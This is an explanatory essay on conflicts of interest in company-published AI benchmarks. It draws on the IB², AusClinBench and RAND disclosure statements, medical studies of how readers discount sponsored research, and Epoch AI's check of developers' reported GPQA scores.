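Iterate.ai's benchmark paper doesn't name the provider that hosted one model, Qwen3.6-27B, because the provider's terms forbid benchmarking. The paper acknowledges that readers can't reproduce this result, but keeps it in the table and marks it. Readers also can't find out whether Iterate does business with that provider.

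### Why leaving out the company's products doesn't remove the bias

Iterate left its own products out of the ranking, but Stenstrom and colleagues warn that "an absent row does not address" instrument-fitting bias. The company had still developed the test on its own systems, while outside systems were tested only on the finished version.

This could favour one outside system over another. In an invented example, a company drafts 200 tasks, and two outside models, X and Y, would each solve 60% of them. The company's product runs on an older version of X and tends to fail where X fails. The product fails 100 of the tasks, and the company discards them because it suspects they are unclear. X solves 80 of the remaining 100 tasks but would have solved only 40 of the discarded ones, while Y would solve 60 in each group. The published ranking therefore shows X with 80% and Y with 60%, although the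 models are equally good on the full set and the company's product is not in the table.

If the company instead keeps only the tasks that its product fails, X scores 40% and Y still scores 60%. To tell whether IB² is biased and in which direction, readers would need to know which models Iterate's systems used during development, how those systems scored and which draft tasks the company dropped. The paper reports none of this.

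A test's rules can favour some systems too, and two of Iterate's rules had a large effect on the ranking. One requires the final answer to be bare JSON, a format that other software can read directly. GLM often put valid JSON inside ordinary sentences, including in 17 of the 18 tool-use tasks, and scored 5 out of 100 on that group. Each group counts for a seventh of the total, so those 17 answers were worth up to

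17 / 18 × 100 / 7 ≈ 13.5

points overall. GLM finished 12.2 points behind the next system. It might have caught up under a more lenient rule if nearly all of those answers were correct. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that more tolerant software would recover most of GLM's wrapped answers. They refused to rescore them because they had already seen the results, and changing a rule at that point would have created a new opportunity for bias.

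The other rule allows at most twelve tool calls per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran out of calls on 11 tasks. Counting only valid answers would have moved Luna from fifth place to first. That comparison favors Luna because it leaves out the tasks on which the model got stuck, but it shows how much such a limit can affect a ranking.

Both rules are defensible because businesses often need answers that software can read, and unlimited tool use costs money. But a company whose own products return bare JSON and finish within twelve calls would naturally see these rules as normal and have little reason to notice that they disadvantage other designs. No evidence shows whether this happened at Iterate.

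DevRev, which also sells business AI, did the opposite and published its test data with its own product's scores at the top, according to Compare the Cloud's *DevRev opens its enterprise AI benchmark to the industry*. A company's own score can help readers judge a test, because an unusually large lead would suggest that the test fits the product. Iterate avoided promoting its products by leaving them out, but it also withheld that information.

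Stenstrom and colleagues suggest a better remedy, applying their procedure to someone else's public dataset. The tasks would then no longer reflect Iterate's products, and outsiders could inspect them. If Iterate ran the test itself, it would still choose the dataset and the limits.

### Two statements that are more specific

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks measures for protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, wrote it with staff from companies and other institutions, using the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. It isn't a benchmark, but several of its authors work for companies that could profit from it.

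The disclosure links specific recommendations to the companies that could benefit from them. Three authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI systems, and two of them co-founded the company and hold shares in it. According to the statement, recommendations on attack testing, audits, public-private partnerships and security standards could expand the market for Irregular's services. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Watertight could benefit from recommendations on managing agents' risks, controlling their permissions and formally verifying security properties.

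With this information, a reader can mark the affected items in the rankings. Five of the ten priorities that the experts rated most important are on one of the two companies' lists. That doesn't show bias, because good security advice will often create work for security companies. But the authors also disclose that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the rankings. If they had declared only their employers, readers would have had to work out both connections themselves.

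RAND also gave the disclosure to independent reviewers before they read the paper. It asked them whether the method could systematically favour the companies with an interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The statement doesn't include the reviewers' answers. It also doesn't mention any interest held by Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company that employs another author.

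Daniel Epstein, the general practitioner who wrote *AusClinBench*, names his consultancy, The Long Game Project, as a possible beneficiary. He goes further by also disclosing that the benchmark's future depends on its results.

Before testing any model, Epstein set a rule for deciding whether to continue the project, based on the 95% confidence interval for the leading model's accuracy. If the whole interval was below 90%, he would conclude that models fail and continue. If it was entirely above 90%, he would stop. If it included 90%, he would need more questions. In September 2026, after seeing results, he raised the threshold to 95%, arguing that an error rate of one in ten was too high for clinical rules. He told readers that this change made it easier to reach the verdict that would continue his project.

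So far the change hasn't affected the outcome. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%. Its interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0% and includes both thresholds. But Epstein calculates that if two of the answers he marked as correct turned out to be wrong, the interval would run from 85.3% to 94.9%. Models would then fail under the new threshold, while the result would still be inconclusive under the old one. Because he disclosed the change and its date, readers can make this comparison themselves.

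### A model disclosure statement

Suppose an invented company, Tarnwick, sells customer-service chatbots. It releases HonestDesk, a test of whether such chatbots mislead customers. A full but short disclosure could read as follows:

> All four authors work for Tarnwick and own shares in it. Tarnwick sells two of the chatbots in the ranking, and high scores for these products, or low scores for competitors, could increase its sales. Tarnwick also advises businesses on chatbot safety. If buyers or regulators adopt HonestDesk, demand for this advice could grow, and Tarnwick would control a test used to judge its competitors. Publishing a safety test may improve Tarnwick's reputation, whatever its chatbots score. Tarnwick does not currently use HonestDesk to decide whether a product is safe to release. Tarnwick paid for this work, including $3,100 to run the models. It buys AI models at a discount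 from Orrin, a company in the ranking. No ranked company paid for the study or saw the results before publication. Tarnwick's staff wrote the questions while testing its own chatbots, which ran on an Orrin model, and dropped 150 of 550 draft questions. This may favour Tarnwick's chatbots and other systems that use Orrin models. Staff also chose the judge model and ran every test. Managers approved publication after seeing the results. Of the 400 final questions, 300 are private. Three employees can read them, but the team that trains Tarnwick's chatbots cannot. This statement was last updated on 1 October 2026.

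The statement's first paragraph covers the commercial interest, and the next two cover the positioning and credibility interests. Like the security agenda, the statement names the products and services that could benefit. Like Iterate.ai's paper, it discloses that the company developed the test on its own systems, but it also names the underlying model, so readers know which results to treat with more caution. The sentence about the managers' approval addresses Epstein's point that authors may have a stake in a particular result.

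None of the three real statements mentions a credibility interest. The sentence about release decisions makes that interest easier to judge, because reputation may be the main motive for publishing a test the company doesn't use. A company that does use the test could say so and give an example of a release it delayed.

### What readers still can't check

Readers would learn from this statement that HonestDesk may favour systems built on Orrin models, but not whether any bias adds one point or ten to those systems' scores. They would also have to trust Tarnwick that its training team can't read the private questions.

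The most serious remaining problem is that the test set is sealed. Stenstrom and colleagues published IB²'s scoring rules and seven complete sample tasks, one for each group. They wrote the samples after the test runs and say they show how the scoring works, not whether the real tasks are any good. An outsider can check the arithmetic but can't see whether a real question is ambiguous, has a wrong answer or closely resembles something an Iterate product does.

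An error in *AusClinBench* shows why access to the questions matters. One question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had based the answer on a 2017 article, but the Australian guideline changed in 2020, so 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer. He found and corrected the mistake himself. The question was one of the 30 in the benchmark's public sample, so another doctor could have found it too. The other 112 questions are private, and no independent clinician has yet reviewed the answers.

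A similar mistake in IB² could change the order of the leading systems. The single-tab spreadsheet group has only ten tasks, so each is worth up to 100 / (10 × 7) ≈ 1.4 points overall. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 0.97 points. Stenstrom and colleagues don't claim this lead is meaningful, and they treat the top nine systems as one group. A single faulty task couldn't close the 15-point gap between those nine and the tenth-place system, but a fault that affected many tasks might.

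Iterate.ai's benchmark paper cites Bansal and Maini's warnings about private test sets and concedes that its own safeguards don't fully address them. It argues that a reader who rejects the scores can still use the published procedure. That is true, but the scores matter more than the procedure to the many readers who will want to know which system to buy.

Iterate plans a controlled service for running other systems on the sealed tasks, which would let outsiders confirm the scores. But a faulty question would produce the same faulty score each time, so someone without a stake in the results would have to read the questions, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and report how many were unfair or wrong. Stenstrom and colleagues require two independent people to review the answers before they finalise the benchmark, but don't say whether the reviewers will come from outside Iterate.

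## How readers respond to disclosure, and whether distrust is warranted

Tarnwick's hypothetical disclosure would give readers plenty of reasons to be careful with its ranking, but it protects them only if they then trust the ranking less, and by roughly the right amount. Much of the research on how people react to such disclosures comes from medicine, where doctors often have to judge studies funded by drug companies. Applying that research to AI benchmarks is an inference, because a doctor reading about a drug trial and a buyer reading a leaderboard know different things and face different risks.

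### Doctors reading trial summaries

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in which doctors trusted research less when a drug company had funded it. They wrote 27 abstracts of invented drug trials, using every combination of three drugs, three study designs and three versions of the funding. Some abstracts mentioned no funding, some named the US National Institutes of Health as the funder, and some named a drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest.

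In one study, the 269 doctors who responded were less willing to believe and act on a trial's findings if industry had funded it, according to a summary by the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. The centre disclosed that one of the study's authors was a former fellow. The doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials if industry had funded them. This worried the researchers, who thought that credibility should depend mainly on a trial's methods.

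Two other experiments with doctors found no clear sign that disclosure lowered their trust. For *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues prepared three versions each of 75 real abstracts of industry-funded trials. The first left out the funding, the second named the company that paid, and the third named the company and listed the authors' ties to industry. Each of 354 French general practitioners read a single abstract and rated their confidence in its conclusions from 0 to 10.

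Compared with no disclosure, naming the funder changed the average rating by +0.2 points (95% interval −0.6 to 1.0). Naming the funder and the authors' ties changed it by −0.4 points (−1.3 to 0.4). The researchers designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a drop of about one point remains possible. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a company's own benchmark, because 58 of the 75 trials had industry employees among their authors.

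In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists one of four versions of an abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug. The average credibility rating was 4.64 out of 10 when the abstract disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the same psychiatrists' average agreement that a drug company can influence study results was 8.0 out of 10.

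Readers' own financial ties may also affect how credible they find research. In an exploratory analysis, psychiatrists who had recently received money from a drug company rated the abstract 1.27 points more credible than the others did. Only 14 psychiatrists had received such money, so the estimate is rough.

### Peer reviewers who saw the declarations

Peer reviewers read the whole paper and know they are supposed to look for faults. *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which doesn't normally show reviewers what authors have declared. The trial covered 1,480 real manuscripts and 838 reviewers over more than three years. Some reviewers received the authors' ICMJE declarations by email and others didn't. For 888 manuscripts, the researchers had at least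 one review from each group, so they could compare ratings of the same paper.

Reviewers who received the declarations gave an average rating of 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't (95% interval for the difference, −0.05 to 0.14). For the 319 manuscripts with a declared interest, reviewers who knew about it gave ratings 0.11 points higher (−0.05 to 0.26). In an earlier study, the journal's editors typically said it would take a difference of 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper. The trial was therefore large enough to rule out an effect that would matter to them.

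Of the reviewers who received the information, 78% remembered seeing it. Reviewers also strongly believed they could correct for a declared interest. But when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given had they been in the other group, the average answer was 2.67, almost the same as the real average of 2.69.

### Why these results differ

John and colleagues suspect that experiments with invented abstracts exaggerate the effect of disclosure. Participants often read several abstracts with different funding, which draws attention to the funding, and clinicians know they are expected to distrust industry. The French and Dutch doctors each read only one abstract, and neither group clearly discounted the research when a tie was disclosed. These results fit the explanation, although the studies also differed in country, speciality and the kind of tie disclosed.

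The strength of the interest probably matters too. In Kesselheim's industry-funded abstracts, the lead author had a financial interest in the drug company. In the peer review trial, a declared interest could be a government or university grant, and only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with a declaration reported commercial funding. Reviewers mostly disagreed that these 525 manuscripts' authors had significant conflicts (average 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). They might react more strongly to a company that ranks its own product. For the 115 manuscripts with commercial funding, the difference was 0.03 points (−0.24 to 0.30), but the researchers caution that the trial wasn't designed to compare types of funding.

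Reviewers also had no instructions on what to do with a declaration. John and colleagues ask whether reviewers should recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or consult another expert, and note that no consensus exists. Benchmark readers have no instructions or consensus to follow either.

Finally, disclosing an interest can have no effect because readers had already assumed it. A doctor may assume that a drug company paid for a drug trial. Readers of HealthBench would learn little from being told that OpenAI sells models, whereas FrontierMath's first readers had no reason to suspect that OpenAI was involved. Disclosure probably changes readers' judgement most when it reveals something they couldn't have guessed, such as a funder, access to the answers or a discarded test.

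AI practitioners may also already be sceptical of benchmarks. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how useful practitioners find benchmarks, counted 76 comments about problems with existing benchmarks and 14 about areas with enough benchmarks. The counts don't show how many of the complaints concerned a publisher's interests.

### Advisers who exaggerate more after a disclosure

The experiments with doctors and reviewers changed only what readers knew about the research. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) also studied how disclosure affects the person with the conflict, and found that it can make that person's advice worse.

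Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. In it, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins, some as advisers and the rest as estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Advisers earned more either when the estimate was accurate or when it was high, and in one group the suggestion came with a clear note that the adviser would profit from a high estimate.

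| Advisers earned more for | Estimators knew this | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers also gave private estimates and were paid if these were accurate. They suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates when their conflict was hidden, and more than $7 above when it was disclosed. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, so an estimator who subtracted $4 in response to the warning would only have cancelled the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues concluded that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the conflict.

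Advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations in further experiments and again found that disclosure can backfire. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They too warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and say it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

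Numbers can also influence people who know they should ignore them. In another experiment that Cain reports, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, but the warnings had no significant effect. A reader who sees that a company's model scored 95% may likewise find it hard to ignore the number, even after reading the disclosure statement.

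It is less clear that disclosure would lead companies to exaggerate more. Advisers in the experiment could give any number they liked, while a benchmark score comes from a procedure that others can often inspect or repeat. A disclosure added in September also can't have affected a ranking that the company calculated in June. If the company plans from the start to disclose its interest, the risk is greater in the parts that leave room for judgement, such as the choice of test or the claims in a launch post. John and colleagues mention the opposite possibility that researchers who know they must disclose will tone down their recommendations or avoid the conflict altogether.

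Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-wrote the original coin-jar study, so he has some stake in this debate. But the objection applies well to benchmarks, where a company's choices can favour its own model without anyone lying.

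### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

Whether readers discount too little depends on how biased sponsored research is. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, has pooled many studies of this bias. An earlier version of its review covered 48 papers. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, its main findings were that industry-sponsored studies more often found that a drug or device worked, less often found harms and more often concluded that a treatment was beneficial. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the 2017 update, which included 75 papers comparing more than 8,000 trials, came to the same or similar results.

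The degree of company involvement also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Favourable results were also more common when at least one author was an industry employee (91.5% against 78.8%). Publishing the full protocol was not associated with fewer favourable results (89.7% for trials that made it available against 84.0% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance).

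These percentages overstate the bias if companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that have already done well in small ones. Favourable trials may also attract more citations. But sponsored trials more often favour the sponsor even after researchers account for study quality, according to earlier work cited by John and colleagues. If that is right, Kesselheim's doctors had some reason to discount well-designed trials too, though the experiment can't show whether they discounted them by the right amount.

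A conflict of interest can influence how authors describe their results more than the results themselves. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Of the 22 reviews whose authors had ties to the food industry, 4 had results favourable to the drinks, but 18 had favourable conclusions. Of the 9 reviews by authors without such ties, none had favourable results and one had a favourable conclusion. In 13 of the 31 reviews, authors had conflicts of interest that they didn't disclose in the article.

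A similar pattern is possible in AI, and the launch posts for GDPval and Petri both presented the results more favourably than the longer papers did. Readers therefore have reason to be more sceptical of a company's summary than of its table of scores.

### Whether AI companies inflate their scores

Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with its own scores. It used eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

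| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and DeepSeek reported a slightly lower one. Across all seven, the reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. Epoch's standard errors, treated as independent, give that average a standard error of about 1.0 point and a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 3.1 points. The comparison rules out large average inflation across these companies,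 but not small inflation. Comparing answers question by question would be more sensitive, because both sides used the same questions.

Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation seems rare, but warns that the result may not apply to other tests. GPQA leaves little room for discretion, since the model only has to choose an answer. Even so, The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that another Epoch analysis found one model's GPQA score varied between 74% and 80% depending on the settings. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone moved scores by up to 15 percentage points. The two published FrontierMath scores for o3 differed by about the same amount.

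Epoch has a financial interest of its own because some of these developers pay it for work, though an evaluator would also benefit from a reputation for catching inflated scores.

All of this evidence concerns who ran the test. None of the eight developers was testing its model on a benchmark it had published itself, so accurate GPQA scores don't show that a company's own benchmark is fair. OpenAI could report its models' HealthBench scores accurately and still have chosen questions or a judge that favored those models.

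There is much less evidence on whether it matters who wrote the test. SemVerBench found that models had no significant advantage on questions written by their own vendor's models, but it could have missed a modest one. The Decoder also mentions a study of 445 benchmark papers that found flaws in the definitions, task selection or statistics of nearly all of them. The article doesn't compare company benchmarks with academic ones, so it gives no reason to think that companies write worse tests, though it does suggest that a university's name doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

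The medical evidence is relevant to both the design and the running of a test, because drug companies that sponsor trials often help with both. It is probably the best available guide to the direction of the bias in a company's own benchmark. It can't establish the size of that bias, because drug trials follow registered plans and legal standards that benchmarks lack, while outsiders can rerun many benchmarks far more cheaply than a trial.

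### How much a reported lead should count

Without a measured bias, a reader can still work out how much a company's claim is worth under different assumptions. Suppose that, before seeing any results, a reader thinks it equally likely that a company's model is better than its main rival or that it isn't. If the model is better, the company reports a lead 90% of the time. If it isn't better, the company still reports a lead with probability r, through luck, a convenient choice of test or careful tuning. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is better, given a reported lead, is

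(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × r) = 0.9 / (0.9 + r)

| Chance of reporting a lead when the model isn't better (r) | Probability that the model is better, given a reported lead |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the company reports a lead equally often in both cases, so its report provides no evidence either way. A reader who trusts the company less should therefore move back towards what they believed before the report, but shouldn't conclude without other evidence that the model is worse.

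Even when a company reports every number accurately, choosing among tests can have an effect similar to values of 30% and 60%. In the earlier example of a company that publishes the most favourable of five tests, its model shows a lead of at least 3 points over an equally good model 58% of the time, compared with 16% on one test chosen in advance. If the company's model is really 3 points better, assumed here to be the only other possibility, such a lead appears 97% of the time with the most favourable of five tests and 50% of the time with the single test.

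If the company ran only one test, a reader who starts from even odds and sees the lead should put the probability that the model is better at 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.16), or about 76%. If the company picked the best of five tests, the probability is only 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.58), or about 63%. A reader can't tell these cases apart without knowing how many tests the company ran, so disclosing that number would be more useful than adding another sentence about the company's commercial interest.

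The same method shows that the share of favourable results in medicine can't settle how large a discount should be, because the published percentage fits different assumptions about how many of the drugs were really better. If half of the drugs in the industry-funded trials were better, a favourable rate of 92% would mean that at least 84% of the trials of the other drugs also came out favourable. A favourable result would raise the probability that a drug was better from 50% to at most 54%. If 80% of the drugs were better, a favourable result could raise the probability from 80% to as much as 87%.

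### When a result against interest is convincing

A company that reports its own defeat often deserves more trust than one that reports a win. Take the company with r at 60%, whose reported lead moved the reader only from 50% to 60%. Suppose it publishes a result with its rival ahead 20% of the time when its own model isn't better, and 2% of the time when it is. In the remaining cases it publishes nothing. If it does report that the rival is ahead, the probability that its own model isn't better is

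0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 91%

When a company's benchmark ranks a competitor's model above its own, the result is convincing because the company would hardly ever publish it, by mistake or on purpose, if its own model were better. How often the company publishes such results matters less, because even if it hid most of them, the few it published would still be good evidence.

The calculation changes if the company gains by looking impartial. It might then publish a narrow defeat on a test its customers don't care about, even when its model is better overall. If it publishes a defeat 10% of the time when its model is better, instead of 2%, the probability falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10), or about 67%. A defeat is more convincing if it is likely to hurt the company, for example by reducing sales of its newest product. It is less convincing if the losing model is about to be replaced, or if the company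 can call the difference negligible.

When a company's benchmark ranks a competitor first, readers also need to check which of the company's claims that result supports. Claude's first place on OpenAI's GDPval is evidence that the ranking wasn't rigged, but it doesn't support OpenAI's broader message that AI is approaching expert quality. Similarly, Gemini's lead on Anthropic's even-handedness test doesn't show that Anthropic's definition of fairness is a good one.

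Tijdink and colleagues found that the Dutch psychiatrists rated the abstract 0.81 points more credible (95% interval 0.43 to 1.18) when it reported that the new drug worked no better than an existing one and had important side effects. The increase was about the same whether or not the drug's maker had paid for the trial. If the psychiatrists had been thinking about the company's interests, they should have found the unfavorable results more convincing when the company had funded the trial. But a study of this size could have missed a difference of up to about three-quarters of a point, so some of them may have reasoned that way.
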